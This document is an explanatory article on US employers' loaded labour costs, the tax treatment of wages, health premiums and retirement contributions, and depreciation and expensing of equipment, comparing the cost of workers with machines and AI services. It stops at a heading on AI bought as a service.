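# Employee benefits, their tax treatment, and the cost of workers compared with machines

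## What a worker costs beyond the wage

Employee benefits are compensation other than wages, such as health insurance and contributions to a retirement plan. Employers also pay payroll taxes, and in most US states they must insure their workers against injury on the job. The wage and these additional expenses make up a worker's loaded cost, the total an employer spends to employ that person. A firm that buys a machine or subscribes to an AI service pays none of these additional expenses, and tax law treats the purchase differently from a wage. Economists ask how large the difference is and whether it leads firms to automate work they would otherwise have given to people.

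What a worker costs beyond the wage matters most in the United States, where employers finance most private health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *What Are the Recent Trends in Employer-Based Health Coverage?* (2026) that employer plans covered 165.6 million people under 65 in March 2025. Where a government funds health care from general taxation, employers do not pay most of the cost directly.

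### Basic terms

- Benefits are all compensation other than wages. US statistics use the word broadly and count paid leave, bonuses and the employer's share of social insurance taxes alongside health insurance and pensions.
- A payroll tax is a tax on wages that finances social insurance, such as Social Security (public pensions and disability payments) and Medicare (health insurance, mainly for people over 65). The employer pays one part and withholds the worker's part from the paycheck.
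- A deduction is an amount that a business subtracts from its income before it calculates its tax. Businesses deduct wages, health premiums and the price of equipment, although the law has often made them spread the deduction for equipment over several years.
- An exclusion is a rule that leaves a benefit out of the worker's taxable income. An employer can deduct $1,000 whether it spends the money on wages or on a health premium, but the worker owes tax only on the wages.
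- The effective tax rate is the share of what a worker or machine earns for the firm that taxes take before it reaches the worker or investor, after all deductions and exclusions. If an hour of work earns the firm $50 and taxes of every kind take $15 of it on the way to the worker, the rate is 30 percent.
- Incidence means who ends up bearing a cost, whoever makes the payment. An employer that sends a premium to an insurer may recover the money through lower wages or higher prices, and then workers or customers bear it.

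### Hourly costs in the United States

The standard figures come from a quarterly survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In June 2026, private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked, including $32.82 (70.0 percent) on wages and salaries and $14.07 (30.0 percent) on benefits (*Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary*, 2026). The September figures are due on December 16, 2026.

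The survey divides each cost by hours worked rather than hours paid. Suppose an employer pays a worker $30 an hour for 2,080 hours a year, and the worker spends 160 of those hours on vacation and holidays. The $4,800 of leave pay, spread over the remaining 1,920 hours, adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour worked.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) itemises all 18 surveyed benefits for March 2026, when total private-sector compensation averaged $46.60 per hour worked. Some group totals differ by a cent from the sum of their items because of rounding.

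| Component | Cost per hour worked | Share of total | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $32.60 | 69.9% | |
| Paid leave | $3.54 | 7.6% | Vacation $1.77, holidays $1.04, sick leave $0.50, personal leave $0.23 |
| Supplemental pay | $1.90 | 4.1% | Bonuses $1.37, overtime and premium pay $0.44, shift differentials $0.10 |
| Insurance | $3.62 | 7.8% | Health $3.41, short-term disability $0.10, long-term disability $0.05, life $0.05 |
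| Retirement and savings | $1.57 | 3.4% | Defined contribution plans $1.16, defined benefit pensions $0.40 |
| Legally required benefits | $3.38 | 7.2% | Social Security $2.23, Medicare $0.55, workers' compensation $0.42, state unemployment insurance $0.15, federal unemployment insurance $0.03 |
| Total | $46.60 | 100% | |

Health insurance is the largest single benefit. It costs private employers $3.41 an hour, slightly more than all legally required benefits combined. Unemployment insurance costs only 18 cents an hour. Private firms spend a modest amount on retirement, while state and local governments spend $8.83 an hour.

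The survey's 18 items do not include recruitment, training, office space or benefits administration, so the true loaded cost of a worker is somewhat higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026), which draws on the same National Compensation Survey, reports that 6,670 private establishments responded in March 2026 and 6,780 refused. The agency adjusts its estimates for nonresponse, but differences of a few cents between small items still deserve little weight.

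The Bureau of Labor Statistics will drop workers' compensation, which pays for medical care, rehabilitation and cash benefits after a workplace injury, from its employer cost statistics starting with the December 2026 data, to be published in March 2027. *Removing Workers’ Compensation Costs from the Employer Costs for Employee Compensation (ECEC)* (2026) explains that employers answer this question much less often than the others, and that the item makes up only about 1 percent of compensation. Without it, the March 2026 benefit share would have been 29.4 percent instead of 30.1. A small fall in the published share next year will therefore not mean that workers cost less.

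Private employers' benefit costs rose 3.9 percent in the year to September 2026, faster than the 3.1 percent rise in wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Health insurance costs have been rising faster still. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, reported that they rose 5.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 3.4 percent for wages, and said this pattern began in early 2025. For most of the period after the pandemic, wages had been the main reason employers' costs went up.

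### Thirty percent or forty-three percent

Benefits of $14.07 make up 30 percent of the $46.89 in total compensation and add about 43 percent to the $32.82 wage. If *s* is the benefit share of total compensation, the mark-up on wages is *s*/(1 − *s*), which here is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

Published accounts often give the cost of benefits as a percentage without saying whether it is a percentage of wages or of total compensation, so people confuse the two. Construction Coverage's *cost of employing workers in the united states*, a page on a commercial website, takes 2025 averages from the federal survey ($13.49 of benefits on $31.89 of wages) and reports a "labor burden rate" of 42.3 percent. Rosanes (2026), in *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits*, correctly gives benefits as 30 percent of total compensation, but the headline rounds this up to a third. A reader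 who took the headline literally would infer that benefits add 50 percent to wages.

An annual salary already includes pay for vacation and holidays, so adding 43 percent to it counts paid leave twice. In the March 2026 averages, wages and paid leave together come to $36.14 per hour worked, and all other costs add $10.46, or 29 percent. At that rate, a worker with a $60,000 salary costs about $77,400 a year. Adding 43 percent would give $85,800.

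The survey counts vacation pay, overtime premiums and bonuses as benefits, but they are effectively wages, since workers receive them in cash and owe ordinary tax on them. A firm that replaced paid vacation with a matching raise in hourly pay would spend about the same, and its workers would take home about as much. In March 2026 paid leave and supplemental pay made up $5.44 of the $14.01 in benefits. The remaining $8.57, which went to insurance, retirement and legally required payments, is the better measure of what employers spend on workers beyond their pay. It equals 18 percent of total compensation, or 23 percent of cash pay.

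Paid leave still matters in a comparison with a machine, since an employer pays for those hours and gets no output from them. But it should be counted as part of the price of labour time. The tax rules that treat benefits differently from wages mostly concern the $8.57.

### How the cost varies with pay

Costs vary widely around the averages. The March 2026 release also gives private employers' costs for workers at the 10th percentile of the wage distribution (nine in ten workers earn more), the median, and the 90th percentile.

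| Cost per hour worked | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $14.88 | $24.15 | $60.39 |
| Paid leave | $0.48 | $2.24 | $8.04 |
| Supplemental pay | $0.31 | $1.31 | $4.14 |
| Insurance | $0.72 | $3.51 | $6.77 |
| Retirement and savings | $0.10 | $0.82 | $4.20 |
| Legally required benefits | $1.57 | $2.75 | $6.16 |
| Total compensation | $18.06 | $34.78 | $89.70 |
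| Benefits as an addition to wages | 21% | 44% | 49% |

The cost of legally required benefits rises roughly in proportion to pay, because most of it is payroll tax, which is a percentage of wages. It is about 10 cents per dollar of cash pay at the 10th percentile and the median, and between 8 and 9 cents at the 90th.

Insurance equals about 5 percent of the wage at the 10th percentile, 15 percent at the median and 11 percent at the 90th. The fall from the median to the 90th percentile is what one would expect if insurance cost roughly the same for each covered worker, whatever the wage. Insurance should then be the largest share of the wage in the lowest-paid jobs, but the average share is smallest there.

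The reason is that many low-paid workers have no coverage through their jobs, and the survey averages them in at zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 71 percent of private-sector workers had access to a medical plan in March 2026 and 46 percent took part in one. In the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 39 percent had access and 19 percent took part, compared with 94 and 68 percent in the highest-paid quarter. Some of the low-paid workers without access are in firms that offer a plan only to other staff. KFF found that 60 percent of lower-paid workers had an employer that offered insurance to at least some employees, compared with 80 percent of all adult workers under 65.

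The $0.72 at the 10th percentile therefore combines many zeros with a few large premiums, and almost no employer pays that amount for a worker. Dividing the average cost of health insurance, $3.41 an hour, by the 46 percent of workers who take part gives a rough estimate of the real cost, about $7.40 an hour for each covered worker. That is probably too high for low-paid workers, who may get cheaper plans. Even so, an employer that extended typical coverage to someone earning $15 an hour would raise the cost of that worker by a far larger fraction than the table suggests.

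Part-time jobs show the same pattern. Full-time private-sector workers cost an average of $54.00 an hour in June 2026, including $17.03 in benefits, while part-time workers cost $25.20, including $5.05 in benefits. Only 23 percent of part-time workers had access to a medical plan in March, compared with 87 percent of full-time workers. Legally required benefits, which employers cannot avoid by cutting hours, made up 9.1 percent of the hourly cost of part-time workers and 7.0 percent of that of full-time workers.

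As a share of wages, insurance adds most for occupations in the middle of the pay scale. In March 2026, private employers paid office and administrative support staff $25.00 an hour in wages and spent another $3.98, or 16 percent, on insurance. Insurance added 11 percent for managers and professionals and between 7 and 8 percent for service workers. Region matters less than occupation, with benefits ranging from 28.4 percent of compensation in the South to 31.5 percent in the Northeast in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation for the Regions* (2026).

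### Human costs and tax rules

Some of these costs exist because workers fall ill, get hurt, need rest and grow old, and somebody has to pay for that under any tax system. A machine has no medical or pension costs, but it does have running costs, including electricity, maintenance, software licences or usage fees, and the time of the people who supervise it.

Other differences exist only because of tax law. A legislature decides whether to impose a tax on wages that does not apply to machines, how quickly a firm may deduct the price of equipment, and which benefits are exempt from the worker's income tax. It can remove these differences by changing the rules, even if workers' health and machines' reliability stay the same. Relieving employers of the cost of illness, by contrast, only shifts that cost to someone else.

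Many of an employer's labour costs arise from both human needs and tax rules. People need pensions because they grow old, but Congress chose to finance Social Security with a tax on wages. If it financed the same pensions with a tax on consumption, the cost of labour would no longer include the $2.23 an hour that private employers now contribute, and people would retire just as before. Workers need health insurance because they can fall ill, and the tax exclusion for employer premiums gives them a reason to get it through an employer instead of buying it themselves out of taxed wages. The exclusion benefits workers because a dollar of premium buys more coverage than a dollar of wages would after tax.

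## How tax law treats wages, health premiums and retirement contributions

The tax on a dollar of compensation depends on whether the employer can deduct it, whether the worker owes income tax on it, and whether payroll tax applies. Employers can deduct nearly everything they spend on staff, including their share of payroll tax, so the tax differences between forms of pay come mostly from income tax on the worker and payroll tax. A non-profit hospital, for example, pays no corporate income tax and gains nothing from a deduction, but it has the same tax reason as a company to offer insurance in place of higher pay.

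| Payment | Does the employer deduct it? | Does the worker owe income tax? | Does payroll tax apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash wages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employer's health premiums | Yes | No | No |
| Worker's own premiums through a Section 125 plan | Yes | No | No |
| Employer's retirement contributions | Yes | Only on withdrawal | No |
| Worker's own 401(k) contributions (traditional) | Yes, as wages | Only on withdrawal | Yes |
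| Worker's own 401(k) contributions (Roth) | Yes, as wages | Yes, but not on withdrawal | Yes |

Parking and transit passes are an exception to the rule that employers can deduct what they spend on benefits. In 2025 workers owed no tax on up to $325 a month of either, but employers have not been able to deduct the cost since 2018, according to the US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*. A company that pays the 21 percent corporate tax and spends $3,900 a year on a worker's parking owes $819 more in tax than it would if it could deduct the money.

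### Wages and payroll tax

The employer and the worker each pay 7.65 percent of wages in payroll tax. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Social Security Changes* breaks this down into 6.2 percent for Social Security, which applies only up to an annual ceiling, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, which applies to all earnings. Together they pay 15.3 percent, which self-employed people owe in full.

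The ceiling on wages subject to Social Security tax is $184,500 in 2026 and will rise to $192,300 in 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The rates will stay the same, so the most an employer can owe in Social Security tax for one worker will rise by $483.60 to $11,922.60, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027*. Workers also pay an extra 0.9 percent Medicare tax on high earnings, starting at $200,000 for a single person, and employers do not match it.

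Because of the ceiling, payroll tax takes a smaller share of high salaries. An employer will owe $4,590 on a $60,000 salary in 2027, or 7.65 percent, and about $16,273 on a $300,000 salary, or 5.4 percent. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) applies the full 15.3 percent to all labour, on the grounds that the ceiling sits near the 95th percentile of income and that most jobs at risk of automation are in the middle of the distribution. That rate is reasonable for clerks and machine operators but too high for a programmer on $300,000, whose last dollar of salary is taxed at 3.8 percent when the employer's and employee's payroll taxes are combined.

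Workers owe income tax on cash wages as well, at rates from 10 to 37 percent. From 2025 through 2028, they can deduct up to $12,500 a year of overtime premiums ($25,000 for a couple filing jointly) and up to $25,000 of tips. Both deductions shrink at higher incomes, and payroll tax still applies to both kinds of pay.

### Health premiums

When an employer pays a health premium, neither the employer nor the worker owes payroll tax on it, and the worker never owes income tax on it. Many state income taxes follow this federal rule. The exclusion cost Massachusetts about $1.45 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to a state budget page.

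The exclusion grew out of wage controls in the Second World War. In 1942 Congress authorised President Roosevelt to freeze wages to hold down inflation, but the controls exempted insurance and pension benefits of a reasonable size. Employers who were short of workers and could not raise wages offered health insurance instead. In 1943 the tax authorities ruled that workers owed no income tax on what their employers paid into group health plans. A narrower ruling in 1953 cast doubt on how much the exclusion covered, and Congress settled the matter by writing it into the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, where it remains as section 106.

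Most workers with coverage pay part of the premium. Under a Section 125 plan, or cafeteria plan, the worker accepts lower cash pay and the employer sends the difference to the insurer, so this money is also free of income and payroll tax. A worker in the 22 percent income tax bracket who pays $2,000 of premiums this way saves $593, and the employer saves $153 in payroll tax. Such plans are common among larger employers. In *How Do Health Insurance Costs Affect Firm Labor Composition and Technology Investment?*, Gao, Ge and colleagues cite a figure of 92 percent for firms with 200 or more employees in 2012. They also point out that a firm with a Section 125 plan has no tax reason to pay a larger share of the premium, because the worker's share is already untaxed.

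People who buy insurance on their own mostly get less favourable treatment. An employee can deduct only the part of their medical expenses, including premiums, that exceeds 7.5 percent of income, and must give up the standard deduction to do so. Self-employed people can deduct their premiums when calculating income tax. Buyers on the public insurance exchanges may receive a tax credit, but generally only if their household income is between 100 and 400 percent of the federal poverty level and no employer offers them affordable coverage.

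### Retirement contributions

Employers finance retirement in two main ways. In a defined benefit plan, the employer promises a pension that usually depends on salary and years of service. In a defined contribution plan, such as a 401(k), money goes into an account in the worker's name, and the eventual pension depends on the contributions and investment returns.

In both cases the employer deducts its contributions, and the worker owes no income tax on them or on the investment income until retirement. The worker then pays income tax on all the money withdrawn, so the law only postpones a tax that it waives entirely for health premiums. Payroll tax never applies to employer contributions. Acemoglu and colleagues treat employer contributions to both pensions and health insurance as untaxed, which is accurate for health insurance but somewhat overstates the tax advantage of pensions.

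Postponing the tax is still worth a good deal. Suppose $1,000 earns a return *r* each year for *n* years, and the worker's income tax rate is *t* both now and in retirement. In a retirement account, it grows to 1,000 × (1 + *r*)ⁿ × (1 − *t*) after tax. If the worker instead takes the $1,000 as wages, saves the rest after income tax and pays tax on the returns each year, it grows to 1,000 × (1 − *t*) × (1 + *r*(1 − *t*))ⁿ. With a 5 percent return, a 22 percent tax rate and 30 years, the retirement account yields $3,371 and the ordinary savings $2,458. The original $1,000 is taxed at 22 percent in both cases, so the $913 difference arises because the retirement account's returns are not taxed each year. The difference would be smaller if the ordinary savings earned mainly dividends and long-term capital gains, which are taxed at lower rates. A worker whose tax rate falls to 12 percent in retirement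 would get $3,803 from the retirement account.

Workers' own contributions to a traditional 401(k) get the same income tax treatment, but payroll tax applies to them because the law counts them as wages first. An employer contribution is therefore a cheaper way to fund an account. An employer can put $1,000 into a worker's 401(k) for $1,000. For the worker to contribute the same amount from a raise, the raise must be about $1,083 to cover the worker's payroll tax, and the employer's own payroll tax brings the employer's total cost to $1,166.

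A worker can also make Roth contributions if the plan allows them. The worker pays income tax on the money when contributing it, but not on qualifying withdrawals. If the tax rate stays the same, the worker ends up with the same amount as with a traditional account. In the example above, the $780 left after tax would also grow to $3,371.

The law limits how much workers can save on these terms. They can contribute up to $24,500 to a 401(k) in 2026 and $25,500 in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Raises 401(k) Contribution Limit to $25,500 for 2027* (2026). Workers aged 50 and over can add $8,500 in 2027, or $11,750 if they are 60 to 63. Percival (2026), in *401(k) contribution limit rises for 2027*, notes that people who earned more than $155,000 from the plan's employer in 2026 must generally make these additional contributions as Roth contributions, and so pay the income tax upfront.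 A separate limit on combined employer and worker contributions is $72,000 in 2026, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *IRS Releases 401(k) and Pension Plan Limitations for 2026* (2025). The exclusion for health premiums has no comparable cap, so it covers even expensive plans in full.

### A raise or a premium

Suppose an employer is deciding between a $10,000 raise and a $10,000 health premium for a worker in the 22 percent bracket who earns less than the Social Security ceiling. The raise costs the employer $10,765, including $765 in payroll tax. The worker pays another $765 in payroll tax and $2,200 in income tax, and takes home $7,035, or about 65 cents for each dollar the employer spends. The premium costs the employer $10,000, all of which goes toward the worker's coverage.

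The worker would need a raise of about $14,215 to buy the same $10,000 policy out of taxed wages, and the employer would have to spend about $15,302 to provide it. Paying the premium directly saves $5,302 in tax.

The comparison assumes that the worker values the insurance at its full price, but many workers do not. It also treats payroll tax as a pure loss, although Social Security pensions depend on the wages a worker has paid that tax on. A worker who receives a premium instead of a raise may therefore get a slightly smaller pension.

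Many readers will expect benefits to add to the tax on employing people. In fact they reduce it. Take a job for which the employer has budgeted $100,000 a year in total:

| | All cash | Cash and a $10,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $92,894 | $83,604 |
| Payroll tax, both sides | $14,213 | $12,791 |
| Income tax saved compared with all cash | | $2,044 |
| Total tax saved | | $3,465 |

The employer spends the same amount on both versions of the job, but about 3.5 percent less of it goes to the government in the version with insurance. Comparing taxes on workers and machines as if all compensation were wages would therefore overstate the tax on labour.

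Benefits put a worker at a cost disadvantage against a machine because the employer has to provide them. If a firm adds a $10,000 health premium to a job without lowering the wage, the worker becomes $10,000 more expensive, and the tax exclusion does not reduce that cost. A firm may add the premium to avoid losing staff to competitors, or because it has 50 or more full-time-equivalent workers and risks a penalty if it does not offer coverage. Removing the exclusion would not help the worker compete with the machine. The employer would still pay the same premium, the worker would owe tax on it, and the employer would also owe payroll tax if Congress removed that part of the exclusion.

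### Who gains most from the exclusion

An exclusion is worth more to people who would otherwise pay a higher tax rate. The table repeats the calculation of the $10,000 raise for single workers at five salaries in 2026, ignoring state taxes and assuming each worker takes the standard deduction. Workers who would keep less of the raise gain more from receiving a premium instead.

| Salary before the raise | Income tax rate | Cost to the employer | Worker keeps | Kept per dollar spent |
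|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 12% | $10,765 | $8,035 | 75 cents |
| $80,000 | 22% | $10,765 | $7,035 | 65 cents |
| $150,000 | 24% | $10,765 | $6,835 | 63 cents |
| $185,000 | 24% | $10,145 | $7,455 | 73 cents |
| $700,000 | 37% | $10,145 | $6,065 | 60 cents |

The gain from the exclusion rises with salary except just above the Social Security ceiling, where neither the employer nor the worker pays the 6.2 percent tax on a raise. A worker earning $185,000 gains little more from the exclusion than one earning $40,000.

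Most low-paid workers have no health plan through their jobs and so get nothing from the exclusion, which widens the gap between high and low earners. Some low-paid workers would do better with cash than with employer-paid premiums. In 2025 a parent of two who earned less than $17,880 received 40 cents from the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers, for each additional dollar of wages. A $1,000 raise would have cost the employer $1,076.50 and left this parent with $1,323.50. A $1,000 premium would have brought no credit. At higher earnings the credit shrinks as wages rise, which makes the exclusion more valuable again.

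An employer's offer of affordable health coverage can also cost a low-paid worker money, because it disqualifies the worker from the tax credit for insurance bought on a public exchange. For a worker in the 12 percent bracket, that credit may be worth more than the exclusion of premiums from taxable income.

The tax treatment of retirement contributions also favors high earners, who postpone tax at higher rates, can afford to save more, and receive far larger contributions from their employers. Congress has created a Saver's Match for people with low and moderate incomes, starting with contributions for 2027. The government will add up to half of the first $2,000 an eligible person saves each year, or at most $1,000. Unlike the tax credit it replaces, the match will also go to people who owe no income tax.

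### What the exclusions cost the government

In its latest estimates, from December 2025, the US Treasury estimates that the government will forgo $313.6 billion in income tax on employer health insurance in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

| Income tax forgone | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 | 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer health insurance | $295.7 billion | $313.6 billion | $3.81 trillion |
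| Defined contribution plans | $156.5 billion | $169.3 billion | $2.06 trillion |
| Defined benefit plans | $71.4 billion | $71.6 billion | $0.72 trillion |

The 2026 figure for health insurance comes to about $1,800 for each of the roughly 166 million people under 65 with employer coverage. The Treasury expects the annual cost to reach $474 billion in 2035.

The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff prepare tax estimates for Congress, produces rather different figures from the Treasury's. *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, reports that the joint committee estimates $240 billion for health insurance and $355 billion for retirement saving in fiscal year 2026. The joint committee's retirement figure may cover more kinds of account, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because the Treasury's retirement estimates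 total only about $295 billion even with individual retirement accounts and plans for the self-employed included. The two official estimates of the health exclusion differ by $56 billion, so neither should be treated as accurate to the nearest billion.

The health and retirement figures also measure different things. The government never collects the income tax it forgoes on a health premium, but it recovers much of the tax on a pension contribution years later. The annual retirement figures are the tax that current savers postpone, minus the tax that people pay on earlier savings. None of the figures show how much Congress would raise by repealing a provision, because the Treasury assumes that people would not change their behaviour. Without the health exclusion, some employers would offer cheaper plans or none at all.

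Both official estimates leave out payroll tax. The Joint Committee counts only exceptions to the income tax, according to an excerpt from its 2023 report published on Tax Notes. The Tax Foundation, a research group that studies tax policy, estimates that the health exclusion reduces income tax revenue by $3.9 trillion from 2025 to 2034, and income and payroll tax revenue together by $5.9 trillion. That total may be somewhat high, since the Treasury's December 2025 figures for income tax over the same ten years add up to only $3.6 trillion. Payroll tax makes up about a third of the Tax Foundation's total, though the government would have paid some of that money back to workers as higher Social Security pensions.

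## How tax law treats equipment, software and AI services

A business deducts a worker's wages in the year it pays them. When it buys a machine, it exchanges cash for an asset it will use for years, so tax law has usually made it spread the deduction over those years, a process called depreciation. The business eventually deducts the full price, but a deduction is worth less the longer the business waits for it.

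### Depreciation and expensing

The tax code sets the number of years over which firms depreciate each type of asset. The period is five years for computers and vehicles, seven for office furniture and 39 for most business buildings other than housing (Joint Committee on Taxation, 2025). Firms deduct the cost of a building in equal annual amounts, but they can deduct more of the cost of equipment in the early years. For a $100,000 computer system, the annual deductions are $20,000, $32,000, $19,200, $11,520, $11,520 and $5,760. They run into a sixth year because the law treats the firm as having bought the system halfway through the first.

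Expensing a $100,000 asset means deducting its whole cost in the first year. *The Section 179 and Section 168(k) Expensing Allowances* (Guenther, 2024) describes this as treating the asset as a current expense, like wages. Economists disagree about whether expensing subsidises machines or only gives them the same tax treatment as labour.

US firms can expense equipment in two ways. The first, Section 179 of the tax code, is for smaller businesses. In 2025 it covered up to $2.5 million of purchases, and the limit fell for firms that bought more than $4 million of equipment. The second, bonus depreciation, has no such limit, and a firm can claim it even if the deduction creates a tax loss.

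### What expensing is worth

Suppose a company that pays the 21 percent corporate tax buys a $100,000 machine. Expensing cuts its tax bill by $21,000 at once. If the company instead takes five equal deductions at the end of each year, it saves $4,200 a year. At a discount rate of 7 percent, those savings are worth about $17,200 today, so expensing is worth about $3,800 more.

| How the company deducts $100,000 | Value today of the tax saved |
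|---|---|
| Expensing | $21,000 |
| Ordinary schedule for five-year equipment | $18,700 |
| Five equal year-end deductions | $17,200 |
| 39 equal year-end deductions, as for a building | $7,100 |

The ordinary schedule already favours early deductions and starts them in the same year as expensing would, so expensing gains the company only about $2,300 over that schedule. The gain also depends on interest and tax rates. At a 3 percent discount rate, the $3,800 gain falls to about $1,800. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate that applied before 2018, it would have been about $6,300, so the 2017 rate cut made faster deductions less valuable.

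An employer pays $4,590 a year in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary, or $3,626 after the deduction for that tax. Over five years, again discounted at 7 percent, that adds up to about $14,900 in today's money, nearly four times the one-time gain of $3,800 from expensing a $100,000 machine. If one such machine replaces one such worker, the firm saves much more by avoiding payroll tax than by deducting the machine's price sooner. The two savings would be roughly equal if the machine cost $400,000.

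### Bonus depreciation since 2002

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002 and has mostly used it to encourage investment when the economy was weak. A firm deducts the bonus percentage of the price immediately and the rest on the ordinary schedule, so a 50 percent bonus on the $100,000 computer system would give a first-year deduction of $60,000.

| When the firm put the equipment into use | Bonus |
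|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 30% |
| 2004 | 50% |
| 2005–2007 | None |
| 2008 to September 2010 | 50% |
| September 2010 to end of 2011 | 100% |
| 2012 to September 2017 | 50% |
| September 2017 to end of 2022 | 100% |
| 2023 | 80% |
| 2024 | 60% |
| 2025, if acquired by January 19 | 40% |
| Acquired after January 19, 2025 | 100%, with no end date |

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act set the 100 percent rate that began in 2017 and scheduled the later reductions. Under that schedule, the bonus would have fallen to 20 percent in 2026 and ended in 2027. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full rate in a budget law called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bonus covers most equipment, purchased software and other assets with depreciation periods of up to 20 years.

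The Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that the change will cost the government $363 billion from 2025 to 2034. The annual cost falls from about $65 billion in 2026 to $16 billion in 2034, because a firm that deducts the whole price of a machine in the year of purchase has nothing left to deduct on that machine later.

Many firms do not use the bonus. The committee estimates that from 2018 to 2022, when the rate was 100 percent, firms claimed it on only about two-thirds of the property that seemed eligible. A company without taxable profits has no tax to reduce, and only 41 percent of the corporations subject to corporate income tax had taxable income in 2022. A loss-making company can carry its deductions forward, but it waits for the benefit much as it would under ordinary depreciation. Corporations with more than $1 billion in annual receipts claimed over 80 percent of all corporate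 bonus deductions.

### Research costs and factory buildings

The 2025 law also restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs. *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025) explains that, starting in 2022, firms had to spread domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over 15. Businesses with gross receipts of $31 million or less may now retroactively deduct their domestic research costs from 2022 onward in full. Larger businesses may deduct whatever they have not yet deducted over one or two years.

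Much research spending goes to salaries, and the five-year rule also applied to software that firms developed for themselves. From 2022 to 2024, a company could therefore deduct a salesperson's pay immediately but had to spread the deduction for the pay of a programmer who was writing new software. Tax law treated that programmer's wages less favourably than equipment, since over the same period the company could deduct at least 60 percent of the price of the programmer's computer in the first year.

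The new rule for factories departs further from past practice by letting owners immediately deduct the full cost of a building used to manufacture, produce or refine physical goods. The United States had never before allowed this for such buildings, according to Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. Construction must begin after January 19, 2025 and before 2029, and the building must be in use before 2031, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *An Analysis of the Special Depreciation Allowance*. Space for offices, research or software development does not qualify.

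Buildings gain more from expensing than equipment does because their ordinary deductions come later. Based on the figures in the first table, expensing is worth about $13,900 for every $100,000 of construction costs, compared with $2,300 for five-year equipment. An owner who stops using the building for production within ten years must pay back part of the benefit.

### The cost of capital

Economists combine these rules in a formula for the cost of capital, the amount a machine must earn each year to be worth buying. Acemoglu and colleagues use this version for a corporation that pays for the machine with shareholders' money:

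*c* = (*r* + *δ*) × (1 − *ατ*) / (1 − *τ*)

Here *c* is what the machine must earn in a year for each dollar of its price, *r* is the return shareholders require, *δ* is the share of its value the machine loses each year, and *τ* is the corporate tax rate. The term *α* is the value today of the deductions on one dollar of equipment, which is 1 with expensing and lower if the firm has to wait to take them. The machine must earn enough to cover its wear and the shareholders' return. The tax on its earnings raises the amount it must earn, and the deductions lower it.

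The $100,000 machine in the earlier example has a required return of 7 percent and loses 15 percent of its value a year. If the firm deducts the price in five equal year-end amounts, *α* is 0.82 and the machine must earn about $23,050 a year. With expensing, *α* is 1, the two tax terms cancel, and the machine must earn $22,000 a year, the same as with no corporate tax.

A simpler case shows why the tax doesn't change the rate of return. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, brings in $107,000 a year later and is then worthless. Expensing saves the company $21,000 at the start, so it has put in $79,000. A year later it pays 21 percent of $107,000 in tax and keeps $84,530, which is a 7 percent return on $79,000. The government has in effect paid for 21 percent of the machine and taken 21 percent of the proceeds.

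In economics, a normal return is one just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. If the machine brings in $130,000 instead, the company still earns the full 30 percent on its $79,000, and the government's $21,000 contribution also grows by 30 percent, to $27,300. The government needs only 7 percent to compensate for the delay, so it collects real revenue from unusually profitable investments even with expensing.

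When a corporation expenses a machine, the effective tax rate on it stays above zero because shareholders still owe tax on their dividends and capital gains. The rate does fall to zero for a partnership or sole proprietorship if the owners invest their own money, since they pay tax only once. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective rate on equipment and software was about 5 percent after the 2017 law.

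### Borrowing to buy machines

A company that borrows can deduct the interest as well as the price of the machine. In the formula, the required return *r* becomes the interest rate multiplied by (1 − *τ*). With a 7 percent loan, the company pays $7,000 in interest in the first year but saves $1,470 in tax by deducting it. The expensed machine now has to earn only $20,530 a year, of which $15,000 covers its loss of value. The other $5,530 is less than the $7,000 in interest that the lender receives.

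The lender's tax determines whether the overall tax rate is negative. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that holders of corporate bonds pay about 17 percent tax on their interest on average. At that rate the lender keeps about $5,820 of the $7,000, which is still more than the machine's earnings after wear. The effective tax rate is then about −5 percent, meaning the government adds to the return.

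The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the rate much lower, at −21.2 percent for corporate equipment bought with debt. The rate is 9.3 percent for equipment bought with shareholders' money. The debt figure is low partly because most interest goes to lenders who pay no tax on it, such as retirement accounts. Firms also deduct the whole interest payment, including the part that compensates the lender for inflation, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues use interest rates after inflation.

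A business can generally deduct interest only up to the amount of its own interest income plus 30 percent of its adjusted taxable income, according to the IRS's *Questions and answers about the limitation on the deduction for business interest* (2026). Businesses with average annual receipts of $32 million or less are exempt in 2026, and others can carry the interest they can't deduct into later years.

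Since 2025, firms have again calculated adjusted taxable income before subtracting depreciation, so expensing new machines no longer reduces the amount of interest they can deduct. For example, a company with $10 million of earnings before interest and depreciation, $4 million of depreciation and no interest income can deduct up to $3 million of interest, compared with $1.8 million under the 2022 to 2024 rules. The Congressional Research Service assumes in its model that corporations can deduct about 98 percent of their interest, so the limit makes little difference for most borrowing.

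### AI bought as a service

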